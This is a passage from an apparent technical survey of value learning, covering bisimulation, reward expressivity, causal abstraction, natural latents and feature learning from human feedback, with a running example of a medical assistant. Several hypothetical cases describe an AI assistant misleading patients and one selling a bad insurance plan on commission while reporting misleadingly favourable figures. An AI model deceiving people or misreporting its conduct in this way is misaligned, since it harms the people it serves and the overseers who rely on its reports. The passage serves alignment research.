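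A newer system, VIBES, aims to learn bisimulation directly, without using distances. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines the groups over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. One network compresses the history into a short code, from which the system must predict the reward and the next code. A second network predicts the next code from the full history. If its predictions are more accurate, the code has lost information it needed, and training corrects this. VIBES had the highest average score on a set of simulated control tasks with strong visual distractions. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) extends the approach from single actions to skills, which are longer courses of action that an agent chooses as a unit.

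Freed and colleagues prove that if a code can meet both requirements exactly, the best codes group histories by bisimulation. They add that their noisy codes can't meet the requirements exactly, and that a code that kept the whole history would satisfy them equally well. The pressure to discard distractions comes only from the code's limited capacity.

All these methods need a reward signal. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that without one, a network that only has to predict its own next representation can represent every state as 0 and always be right. When there is a reward, the network learns the features that this reward depends on. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) considers this a conceptual limitation of bisimulation.

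### When the reward function is unknown

Suppose the agent in the nine-cell grid doesn't know whether it earns its reward for entering the right-hand column or the top row. It could merge the cells of each column under the first reward function, and the cells of each row under the second. No two cells share both a column and a row, so even with only two candidate goals, the agent must keep all nine cells separate and gains nothing from grouping.

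A learner that is unsure among several reward functions can generally merge two states safely only if all of those functions allow it. Walsh and colleagues use a similar rule for agents that move between tasks, keeping any feature that was relevant in an earlier task. They note that the rule may drop a feature the agent needs if the agent has seen few tasks or the new task is unusual. The same problem arises for navigation in *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (2012), where groups of states that have to work for any goal location can't rely on the best route to a particular goal.

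If every reward function is possible, the learner can't merge any two states. To prove this, take two different states s and t and two actions a and b. Write down a table of numbers Q in which Q(s, a) = Q(t, b) = 1 and every other entry is 0. Then define a reward function from the table:

R(x, c) = Q(x, c) − γ Σ P(y | x, c) max Q(y, d)

The sum runs over next states y and the maximum over actions d. If we move the last term to the other side, we get the Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so Q is the Q* of this reward function. The only best action is therefore a in state s and b in state t, and even policy-irrelevance keeps the two apart. The other four definitions never merge states that lack a common best action, so they keep them apart too. ∎

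The proof allows rewards to depend on actions. If they depend only on the state, policy-irrelevance can still merge two waiting rooms when each action leads to the same places from both, because the best action is then the same in both rooms whatever the rewards are. Bisimulation can't merge them, because some reward function gives 1 in one room and 0 in the other. If the reward is the same everywhere, however, bisimulation can put all states into a single group. The differences a learner may ignore therefore depend on which reward functions it considers possible, and the transition probabilities don't determine that.

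Sometimes two situations should not be grouped even though every candidate reward function permits it. Suppose one candidate reward function counts only the patient's health and another only honesty. Each gives +1 if a consultation goes well by its standard, −1 if it goes badly, and 0 if the assistant cancels. At one clinic, half the consultations would go well by both standards and half would go badly by both. At a second clinic, half would go well for health but badly for honesty, and the other half would do the reverse. The assistant learns which kind of consultation it faces before deciding whether to cancel.

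Each clinic is worth 0.5 on health alone, ignoring discounting, because the assistant cancels the bad half of the consultations. The same is true for honesty alone, so the assistant can merge the clinics under either reward function. But a learner that thinks the two functions are equally likely will maximise their average. Under that average, the first clinic is still worth 0.5, while the second is worth 0, because each of its consultations scores +1 on one function and −1 on the other. The learner can avoid this mistake by merging states only if they match on every candidate reward and have the same chances of reaching each of the resulting groups, which makes the groups smaller again.

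### Histories that end in the same state

A model's list of states determines which outcomes it can treat as different. If it has a single state called "recovered", the reward for reaching that state must be the same whether the patient was misled or honestly advised.

Sometimes it is enough to penalize an act when it happens. With the utilities used earlier, misleading the patient lowers the value of a history by 0.2 whether or not she recovers, so a designer could subtract 0.2 when the assistant misleads her. This doesn't work for the view that misleading her matters only if she stays ill. Let h and m be the rewards for honest and misleading advice, and r and i the rewards for recovery and illness. If recovery is equally good after either kind of advice, then h + r = m + r, so h = m. But then h + i = m + i, so illness is equally bad after either kind of advice, which contradicts the view.

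Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that such failures occur whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. In their simplest example, an agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states. The policies that repeat one action are then optimal too, so no reward function can make only the acceptable pair optimal. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states record only the agent's position.

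Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward function. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also give a polynomial-time algorithm that a designer can use in advance to find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. The algorithm only works when the environment is known, though, and a task that has a suitable reward function in each of two environments may have none that works in both.

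Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which preferences over histories a reward on the latest step can express. Besides von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the preferences must have utilities of the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is one step, h is the rest of the history, and the discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 but may differ from step to step. This flexibility rescues the view on which misleading matters only in illness. Let recovery be worth 1 and illness 0. Give honest advice a reward of 0.2 and a discount of 0.8, and misleading advice a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. Both recoveries are then worth 1, illness after honest advice is worth 0.2, and illness after misleading advice is worth 0.

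But no discount in that range can reverse a preference. Suppose a patient asks either to hear every detail of her operation or to be spared the details. A full account is better than a brief one after the first request and worse after the second. If the later state doesn't record her request, any reward for the full account has to be the same in both cases. A discount can then shrink the full account's advantage to zero, but it can't turn it into a disadvantage.

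A reward that depends on the whole history avoids the problem. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for each step can be the change in utility it brings, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the full history. The agent must then remember everything that has happened, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps.

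It usually takes less computation to add to the state only the information the reward depends on. A yes/no variable for "the assistant has misled this patient" splits "recovered" into two states, so a reward function can give 1 if the patient recovered without being misled and 0.8 if the patient was misled. This variable can double the number of states, and each further yes/no variable can double it again.

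The new variable is useful only if some candidate reward function depends on it. If every candidate counts only health, and being misled doesn't change what happens to the patient later, bisimulation will merge the two recovered states again. If misled patients tend to skip their follow-up appointments, bisimulation will keep the states apart, but the assistant will then count misleading patients only as a risk to their health. Designers also need a rule for when to set the variable, because an assistant can mislead someone with a false statement, a true one or a well-timed silence, and they must decide which of these different events should give the variable the same value.

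## Causal abstraction: grouping events that have the same effects

A false statement, a true but misleading one and a well-timed silence are different events, but a patient may react to all three in the same way. One way to decide whether to group them is to compare their effects. Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model predicts the same effects as a detailed one. It doesn't require a goal, unlike the groupings that depend on a known reward, which makes it attractive for a value learner that doesn't have one yet.

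### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model, as defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables represent influences from outside the model, and the model specifies only their probabilities. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. For the patient, the endogenous variables could be whether the assistant misleads her, whether she has surgery and whether she recovers, while her temperament and luck are exogenous. Suppose 60 per cent of patients agree to surgery after honest advice and 80 per cent after misleading advice. Suppose also that 90 per cent recover with surgery and 40 per cent without it. The chances of recovery are then the same as before, at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7 after honest advice and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 after misleading advice.

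An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. The notation do(surgery) means that something outside the model makes surgery happen, which differs from observing surgery. If assistants mislead half of all patients, 57 per cent of those who choose surgery have been misled, because misled patients choose it more often. If a court orders surgery for everyone, the figure is 50 per cent, because surgery no longer depends on the advice.

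A causal model therefore contains what the list of sixteen histories lacked, and it can describe both of the patient's counterparts from the first section. Under do(honest advice), her decision about surgery may change. Under do(honest advice, surgery), we hold it fixed. The model predicts what happens in each case, but it doesn't determine which comparison matters morally.

### Two routes to the same result

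Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Some experiments found that raising it made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, attribute the conflicting results to a bad grouping. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which makes heart disease more likely, and HDL, which makes it less likely. In a toy version, the risk is LDL minus HDL, and a person starts with 100 units of LDL and 50 of HDL. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL raises the total from 150 to 170 and the risk from 50 to 70. A diet that adds 20 units of HDL also raises the total to 170 but lowers the risk to 30, so setting total cholesterol to 170 has no definite effect on the risk.

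Their general condition uses two maps. The map τ translates detailed states into coarse ones, and ω translates detailed interventions into coarse ones. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention i that we allow,

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model

where a "result" is a probability distribution over states. We can intervene in the detailed model and then translate, or translate first and intervene in the coarse model, and we must end up in the same place. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that the coarse model describes only things that somebody could bring about.

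Suppose a learner could merge lies and silences into one event, "misled". If 80 per cent of patients agree to surgery after a lie but only 70 per cent after a silence, the chance of recovery is 80 per cent after a lie and 75 per cent after a silence. The merged event then has no definite effect on recovery, so the condition forbids the merger. If the chance of recovery were the same after both, the condition would allow it.

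Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, say that abstraction means ignoring inessential differences, and that which differences are inessential is to some extent "in the eye of the beholder". But they think exact transformations ignore too much. One of their counterexamples has two models with the same two variables, which we can call frightening advice and fear. In the first model, the advice causes the fear. In the second, the two are unconnected, and the only interventions allowed switch both on or both off. Giving the frightening advice in the first model has the same result as switching both variables on in the second, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though the assistant's advice frightens the patient in only one of them.

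Beckers and Halpern respond with stricter definitions. In a τ-abstraction, τ determines which interventions correspond, so ω can't be chosen separately. This rules out the counterexample. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention in the coarse model must also correspond to one in the detailed model. In a constructive abstraction, the detailed variables fall into non-overlapping blocks, one for each coarse variable, and any left over are ignored.

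Their voting example has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can show two advertisements. Members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way, so the coarse model needs only each group's total vote and the winner to predict the advertisements' effects correctly. But changing one person's vote has no counterpart in the coarse model, because the group's total also depends on the other 32. A coarse model can therefore correctly predict the effects of everything a campaign can do without representing what happens to an individual. Similarly, a hospital's recovery rates by ward might not show that the assistant misled a particular patient.

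Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind, and conjectured that all strong abstractions are constructive apart from a few technical exceptions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) derive most of the competing definitions from one equation, which sets the same two routes equal, but report that researchers still don't agree on which definition suits which situation. They add a stricter definition, which requires each mechanism in the coarse model to match a combination of detailed mechanisms. Earlier definitions required only that the results of interventions match. The stricter definition comes closest to capturing a moral interest in how a result came about, though Lorenz and Tull leave open how many ordinary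 abstractions satisfy it.

### Coarse models that lose information

Real groupings seldom meet the condition exactly. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, imagine an analyst who sorts three insurance plans into cheap and expensive. One cheap plan pays 90 per cent of claims and the other pays 10 per cent, so "buy a cheap plan" has no definite effect. They treat the coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed ones, with probabilities that can vary by company. One company sells the 90 per cent plan four times as often as the 10 per cent plan, and the other company does the reverse. A cheap plan from the first company then pays a claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and one from the second with probability 0.26.

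These figures are right as long as the proportions stay the same. A value learner that acts on the figures may change the proportions and make the figures wrong, just as the assistant that misled every patient made its own estimate of the value of recovery wrong. For example, an assistant that earned commission on the bad plan could sell only that plan and still report that it had recommended a cheap plan with a 74 per cent chance of paying.

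Another solution is to tolerate small errors. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) studies coarse models that are only roughly right. It uses τ-abstractions, on the grounds that exact transformations are too flexible. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, measure the error as the largest distance between the results of the two routes. They also let several detailed models map into different parts of one coarse model. A hospital could use this to combine a detailed study of surgery with a separate study of what assistants tell patients. But an error measured in probabilities doesn't reflect what is at stake, so a half-point change in the chance of a mild headache counts as much as the same change in the chance of death.

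Designers could also use causal abstraction to check whether a trained system distinguishes misled patients from others. The detailed model is the neural network, and the coarse model is an algorithm that researchers think it has learned. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network trained to classify two pairs of objects as alike if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers looked for an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. They couldn't match its steps to sets of individual neurons, but they could after rotating the space of neuron activations.

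If a rotation is acceptable, other maps might be too, but the method can go wrong if the maps are unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Designers who put no limit on the map could therefore always find a "misled" variable. Decision theorists had the same problem with Herb's shares, where unlimited redescription made any choices consistent.

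Geiger and colleagues accept that even these complicated maps show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the maps let us control the network. But they add that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and that whether an explanation is good depends on the goals and interests of the people who use it. A "misled" variable found in examples of false statements would be much better evidence if it also responded correctly to misleading silences.

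### Finding causes in images

Causal feature learning is a method for finding a grouping, so nobody has to propose one first. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed it for images that influence behaviour. In their main example, an image may contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. The vertical bar has no effect, but a hidden factor, present half the time, produces the vertical bar and also makes the behaviour more likely.

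| Bars in the image | Chance of the behaviour when we observe the image | Chance when we create the image ourselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both | 1 | 5/6 |

Drawing a vertical bar on an image doesn't switch on the hidden factor, so the last column averages over its presence and absence. For an image with neither bar, the average is (0 + 1/3)/2 = 1/6. Grouping images by what they predict gives four classes, but grouping them by what they cause gives only two, those with a horizontal bar and those without.

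The general method groups both causes and effects. Two causes c and c′ are equivalent if each effect is as probable under c as under c′, so that p(e | do(c)) = p(e | do(c′)) for every e. Two effects e and e′ are equivalent if every cause makes them equally probable, so that p(e | do(c)) = p(e′ | do(c)) for every c.

Finding these groups by experiment alone could be impractical, since even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images. Chalupka and colleagues' Causal Coarsening Theorem states that, for almost all probability distributions that produce a given set of predictive classes, the causal classes are the same or coarser. Images that predict the same behaviour therefore almost always have the same effect on it. This means the experimenter can find the predictive classes from records, test one image from each (four experiments in the bars example), and merge the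 classes whose effects match.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a distribution drawn at random would practically never be one of them. But hospital managers don't assign assistants to patients at random. A manager might send the misleading assistants to sicker patients until every assistant had the same recovery rate. Honest and misleading advice would then fall into one predictive class even though their effects differ, and a learner that relied on the theorem would never test them separately.

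### Death before 50 and death after 90

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that the method groups some events it should keep separate and also fails to group some that belong together. Their example is a person deciding whether to smoke, and which brand. The table shows the probability of dying at each age, with the person's utility in brackets. The figures are invented and, oddly, give smokers a better chance than non-smokers of reaching 90. The last column gives the sum of each probability multiplied by its utility.

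| | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1,100) | 0.698 (2,100) | 0.026 (2,150) | 1,772 |
| Other brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1,050) | 0.702 (2,050) | 0.024 (2,145) | 1,729 |
| No smoking | 0.001 (−1,000) | 0.05 (1,000) | 0.948 (2,000) | 0.001 (2,050) | 1,947 |

Whatever the person smokes, she is exactly as likely to die before 50 as at 90 or later, so causal feature learning treats these two outcomes as one effect. It treats the two brands as different causes, although the probability of any outcome differs between them by at most 0.004.

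The problem with the brands comes from requiring probabilities to be exactly equal. Allowing a small tolerance would fix it, but no tolerance would fix the problem with the ages, because their probabilities already match exactly.

Merging the ages doesn't immediately change the expected utilities. Because the two ages are equally likely, the learner can value "before 50, or 90 and later" at the average of their utilities, which for Marlboro is 600. It then counts 0.052 × 600 = 31.2 towards the expected utility, which is what the two ages contribute together when valued separately. The same holds for every row, so the learner would still recommend not smoking.

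The merged groups cause harm when the learner's options change. Suppose a new treatment lets every Marlboro smoker who would have died before 50 live past 90 instead. The treatment is worth 0.026 × (2,150 + 950) = 80.6, but the probability of the merged effect stays at 0.052, so a learner that kept its old groups would have no reason to offer it. The learner also couldn't tell a good result from a bad one afterwards, because it would give a death at 45 and a death at 95 the same value. Groups learned from the effects of today's options are safe only for choosing among those options, and a value learner may well find new ones.

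### Grouping by utility

Kinney and Watson's alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning, uses the person's utilities to form the groups. Two effects belong together if they have the same utility as each other whichever cause produced them. No two ages in the table meet this condition, so all four stay separate. Two causes belong together if both have the highest expected utility available or if neither does. Not smoking has the highest expected utility and neither brand matches it, so the brands go into one group.

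But the rule for causes puts every inferior act in the same group. Suppose the table also included chewing nicotine gum, with an expected utility of 1,940, and drinking poison, with −1,000. Neither is the best option, so the rule puts them in the same group as both brands. This is harmless when the best option is available, because the person will choose it. If it isn't, say because she can't give up nicotine, the groups give her no reason to prefer the gum to the poison.

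We could instead group acts only if their expected utilities are equal. That would keep the gum and the poison apart, but it would also separate the two brands again, since their expected utilities differ by 43. A tolerance of 50 would group the brands together, group the gum with not smoking, and leave the poison on its own. But, as with approximate state abstraction, it could also group acts that have a small moral difference.

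The algorithm that Kinney and Watson tested is closer to this version than to their own definition. It takes a list of observed causes and effects, with a utility for each pair. It estimates the expected utility of each cause by regression and clusters causes with similar estimates. It also lists each effect's utility in combination with each cause, and clusters effects with similar lists. Experiments are still needed afterward, because the observed averages may reflect hidden common causes. Kinney and Watson prove a counterpart of the coarsening theorem, so one experiment per cluster is almost always enough.

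In a simulation with 10,000 samples, a cause and an effect each had four values, and a hidden variable influenced both. The original method merged the causes −1 and 1, which predict the same effects. The pragmatic algorithm kept those two apart, because their expected utilities were 4.50 and 7.50, and merged −2 and 2, which both had an expected utility of 2.25. The definition separates only the best cause from the rest, so it would have grouped the cause with utility 4.50 with −2 and 2, losing a distinction that the algorithm kept.

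They also reanalysed 13,140 weeks of wind and sea temperature records from the Pacific. The original method found four wind patterns, including those behind the warm El Niño and the cold La Niña. When Kinney and Watson added a utility function that strongly favoured temperatures near 26 °C, the only distinct pattern was an extreme version of the wind behind El Niño. A fishing fleet and a farmer with different utility functions could therefore get different wind patterns from the same records.

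Kinney and Watson consider the objection that this makes discovery trivial, because the algorithm only returns the interests that someone put into it. They reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. That is a fair answer for a scientist who knows her goals, but it doesn't work for a value learner, which doesn't yet have the utilities that the algorithm needs.

### What remains when nobody supplies the utilities

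As with unknown reward functions, a learner with no information about utilities could merge two acts only if they had the same expected utility under every possible utility function. If utility depends only on the effect, this rule gives exactly the original causal groups. Two acts with the same probability distribution over effects always have the same expected utility. If two acts give some effect e different probabilities, a utility function that assigns 1 to e and 0 to everything else gives them different expected utilities, so the learner can't merge them. The original method therefore keeps every distinction between causes that could matter to someone who cares only about those effects.

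But if utility may also depend on the act, as it does in the smoking table, the learner can't merge any events, just as when every reward function was possible. Ruling out such utility functions means taking a moral position. Suppose an assistant tells a patient a comforting lie that she never discovers, and she would have agreed to surgery anyway. The learner groups the lie with the truth if recovery is the only effect on its list, but separates them if the list also includes whether she believes something false. The calculation is the same in both cases, and the moral disagreement is over which effects to list.

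### Natural latents

Perhaps the list needn't come from anyone's values. People who disagree about almost everything still share concepts such as "temperature" and "tree", which suggests that some groupings reflect the structure of the world. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, discusses a research programme based on this idea in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalise the idea in *Natural Latents*.

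They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities that appear in the agent's model but aren't among the observations. Alice wants to know when her latent must be a function of Bob's, whatever his model looks like. Wentworth and Lorell's answer is that her latent must meet two conditions:

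- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is temperature. In a container of gas that has settled down, we can work out the temperature from any reasonably large portion. Once we know the temperature, the details of one portion give us almost no further information about those of a distant one.

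The proof is short. Bob's latent must satisfy mediation, so once we fix its value, X₁ and X₂ are independent. By redundancy, Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Two independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so Alice's latent must be constant once Bob's is fixed, which means that it is a function of his. For the converse, Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, since either one satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's latent must then be a function of each, and that is redundancy. ∎

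So if both agents use natural latents for the same observations, each can work out the other's. The results also hold when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The same side is nearly always more common in both batches, and the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that is.

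This grouping looks like what a value learner needs, because it comes from the structure of the world and people can be expected to use it too. There is some evidence that concepts converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings, and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. The evidence from networks is weaker than it looks, because most of them learn from the same kinds of human text and photographs, which could explain why they agree with one another and with us.

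The theorem also doesn't guarantee that agents will share a vocabulary. Natural latents don't always exist, and which ones exist depends on which observations we choose and how we divide them. Even when temperature is a natural latent, Bob might simulate every molecule and never use it. Alice's latent is then a function of his, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to compute it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

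For moral purposes, the redundancy condition is a bigger problem. A patient's recovery is probably close to a natural latent, since her blood tests, her walking and her return to work each reveal it. The transcript of a private conversation might show whether the assistant misled her, but her later life might hardly show it at all. Suppose assistants mislead half of all patients, and the later records never make either answer more than 60 per cent likely. Those records then leave at least 0.97 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about whether a patient was misled. A learner that kept only natural latents would keep the recovery and drop the deception. It would therefore merge outcomes that differ only in whether the patient was deceived, which is what led the assistant to mislead patients in the first place.

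The assistant's general honesty is more promising. Wentworth and Lorell show that a die's bias is approximately a natural latent over 1,000 rolls, because the first 500 and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of it. Two large batches of conversations would likewise give nearly the same estimate of how often an assistant misleads people. But an individual roll can't be recovered from the other rolls, and similarly the learner could know that the assistant misleads one patient in ten without knowing which patients it has wronged.

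## Learning from people which features matter

If the structure of the world doesn't pick out the differences that matter morally, a learner can ask people about them. Most methods for this come from robotics, where a robot has to infer from a few demonstrations what someone wants. The reward is usually defined by features and weights. The features, φ, describe a behaviour as a short list of numbers, and the weights, θ, determine how much each number counts. Two behaviours with the same features get the same reward whatever the weights are, so the choice of features determines which differences between behaviours can affect the reward.

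Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give a formula for how well a robot's features φ_R match a person's features φ_H:

ψ = −min ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of robot features)

The squared error is summed over all situations, and the minimum is over linear maps F that try to recover the person's features from the robot's. Missing a feature increases the error, and each extra feature adds a penalty of λ, which the designer chooses. The choice of λ can have moral consequences. Suppose one of the person's features is 1 when an assistant misled a patient and 0 otherwise, and it is 1 in only five situations. Dropping this feature adds at most 5 to the error, so if λ is above 5, the robot scores better without it.

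Nobody can read φ_H directly. The methods differ in what they ask people to do instead.

### Which two behaviours are alike

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show people three robot movements and ask which two are most similar. They assume that two behaviours will seem alike if they match on the features people care about, even if the movements look different. These questions can use behaviours that actually occur, whereas a halving search needs invented mixtures of two histories.

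A neural network φ turns each movement into a list of numbers, and the distance between two movements is d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖². If the person picks p and q as the similar pair and leaves out n, the loss is

L = max(d(p, q) − d(p, n) + α, 0) + max(d(q, p) − d(q, n) + α, 0)

Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all the answers. The margin α sets how much closer the similar pair, p and q, must be to each other than to n. With α = 1, suppose p and q are 2 apart, p and n are 2.5 apart, and q and n are 4 apart. The first term is 0.5, because n is too close to p, and the second is 0. The loss reaches zero once n is at least 1 further from both p and q than they are from each other.

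The robot then uses the trained features to learn each person's reward from ordinary preference questions. People who want opposite things can help train the same features. One person wants a coffee mug kept away from the laptop in case it spills, and another wants it next to the laptop to save space, but both notice the distance.

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in simulation on a small grid world and a robot arm whose movements took 2,037 numbers to describe. Four features mattered in each. With 1,000 similarity questions, SIRL recovered those features better than the rival methods, and rewards built on what it learned predicted new preferences better. With only 100 questions, it did no better than chance on the arm. Networks trained on preferences often did worse than a network with random weights, apparently because they learned features that merely correlated with what people wanted.

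Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about the arm. The features learned from the similarity answers were twice as predictive of the true features as a random network's. They also helped predict people's preferences, including those of people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training. But the gain was much smaller than in simulation, and some participants found it hard to trade off the two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

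The study can't show whether people's similarity judgments reveal which features matter, because the researchers had told participants which two features to consider. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' representation. The simulations didn't test this either, because the program chose the simulated people's answers by computing distances between the true features.

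### Showing a feature or naming it

A person who already knows which feature is missing can demonstrate it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, call such a demonstration a feature trace. To teach a robot about closeness to a laptop, someone places its arm directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The feature should fall at every step, so each earlier position should score higher than each later one. Training treats these as comparisons, with

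P(s scores higher than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

A second part of the loss pushes the starting points of all traces towards one value and the end points towards another. Ten traces of 20 positions give 10 × 190 = 1,900 ordered pairs and 90 pairs whose values should be equal, so a few minutes of teaching produces a lot of data. When an expert taught the features, the robot usually learned more general rewards than a network that learned everything from demonstrations of the whole task. The results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator.

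The robot can also detect that it lacks a feature. If someone pushes its arm in a way that would be inefficient for changing any feature it knows, it infers that the person cares about something else and asks for traces. A medical assistant could make a similar inference when a patient keeps rejecting advice that scores well on every feature it tracks. The patient could then teach it about misleading advice by ordering ten statements from most misleading to most frank. But she can do this only if she recognises that the advice is misleading, and patients who have been misled usually don't realise it.

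Asking for a reason takes less effort. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people compare two ways for a car to drive and then say which feature best explained their preference. The learner assumes that people name feature f with probability proportional to

exp(β × θ_f × |difference in f|)

where β measures how reliably they answer. Suppose one adviser is more honest, which is worth 0.2 to the patient, and the other has a shorter waiting list, which is worth 0.1. If those are the only features and β = 10, she will name honesty 73 per cent of the time. Her answer is therefore evidence about the weights as well as about which feature she noticed.

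Ten drivers answered 20 questions with the follow-up about features and 20 without it. In new traffic situations, they preferred the driving learned with the follow-up 74 per cent of the time. In a pilot, people also compared drives more consistently when they were asked about features. One likely reason is that the algorithm then chose pairs of drives that differed in only a few features, which made them easier to compare.

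People could choose only from the seven features on the designers' list. If "misled" isn't on the list, a patient who objects to deception has to choose another feature, and the learner will give weight to the wrong one.

### Language models that propose the features

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly had language models supply the list. This works because people's remarks often name what matters to them, which a demonstration doesn't. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, give a language model an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and a description of the scene in 19 numbers. The model marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then adds random noise to each number in turn and penalises any change in reward that comes from an irrelevant one:

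L = Σ (1 − m_j) × |reward with number j changed − original reward|

The robot researchers could have deleted the irrelevant numbers, but then the robot couldn't recover if a number had been wrongly marked irrelevant. The penalty leaves those numbers in the description and pushes the reward towards not depending on them. Broome's principle offered the same choice between merging two outcomes and requiring indifference between them, and the researchers preferred indifference for much the same reason. If an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the person's demonstration with the shortest route and works out what the person was avoiding. The method did up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

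A list of features can also include irrelevant features or define a feature too narrowly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits the list after each spoken-style correction. If someone says not to spill coffee on a laptop, FLEX can add distance from the laptop, widen it to distance from any electronic device, and drop distance from a wooden bowl. In seven navigation tests, where 1 is the best possible reward, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and a language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored as low as 0.64.

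Widening a feature to cover related cases matters most for a moral learner. Someone who complains that an assistant lied about a drug would probably also object to it withholding information about one, and a learner that recorded only "false statements about drugs" would need a new complaint for each variation. But how far to widen a feature is a moral decision, and FLEX leaves it to a language model's common sense. Its designers report that this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The twelve people who tried the system rated it better than the alternatives at understanding their intentions, but the researchers had assigned them conventional preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX used GPT-4o, which is well behind today's models, but a better model might still drop a feature because few people care about it.

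In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people choose between two clips of a robot in identical surroundings and label their reasons. The reward model learns to predict both the choice and the labels, which gives it some guidance about why a clip was better. *FaST* (2025) automatically finds relevant features of chatbot answers, writes a description of each feature, and scores every answer on it from 1 to 5. For humour, 1 is completely serious and 5 is highly playful. *FaST* then learns each user's preferences from those scores.

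These systems need less human effort than SIRL's hundreds of questions, and they can start without a complete list of features. But their tests involve coffee, candles and jokes, so the results don't show that a language model would propose the right features for a moral question on which people disagree.

### Fifty actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, applied the idea of similarity to moral judgements. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People scored how moral each action was and, separately, rated how similar the actions were in pairs, of which 1,225 are possible.

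A learning program then had to learn the morality scores by trial and error. Its only initial information about the actions was a table of how similar they were to one another, and each version of the program used a table from a different language model. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose an action from a small selection and received a noisy version of that action's score. The selections were drawn from only 25 of the actions. The researchers then stopped the program's learning and tested it on the other 25.

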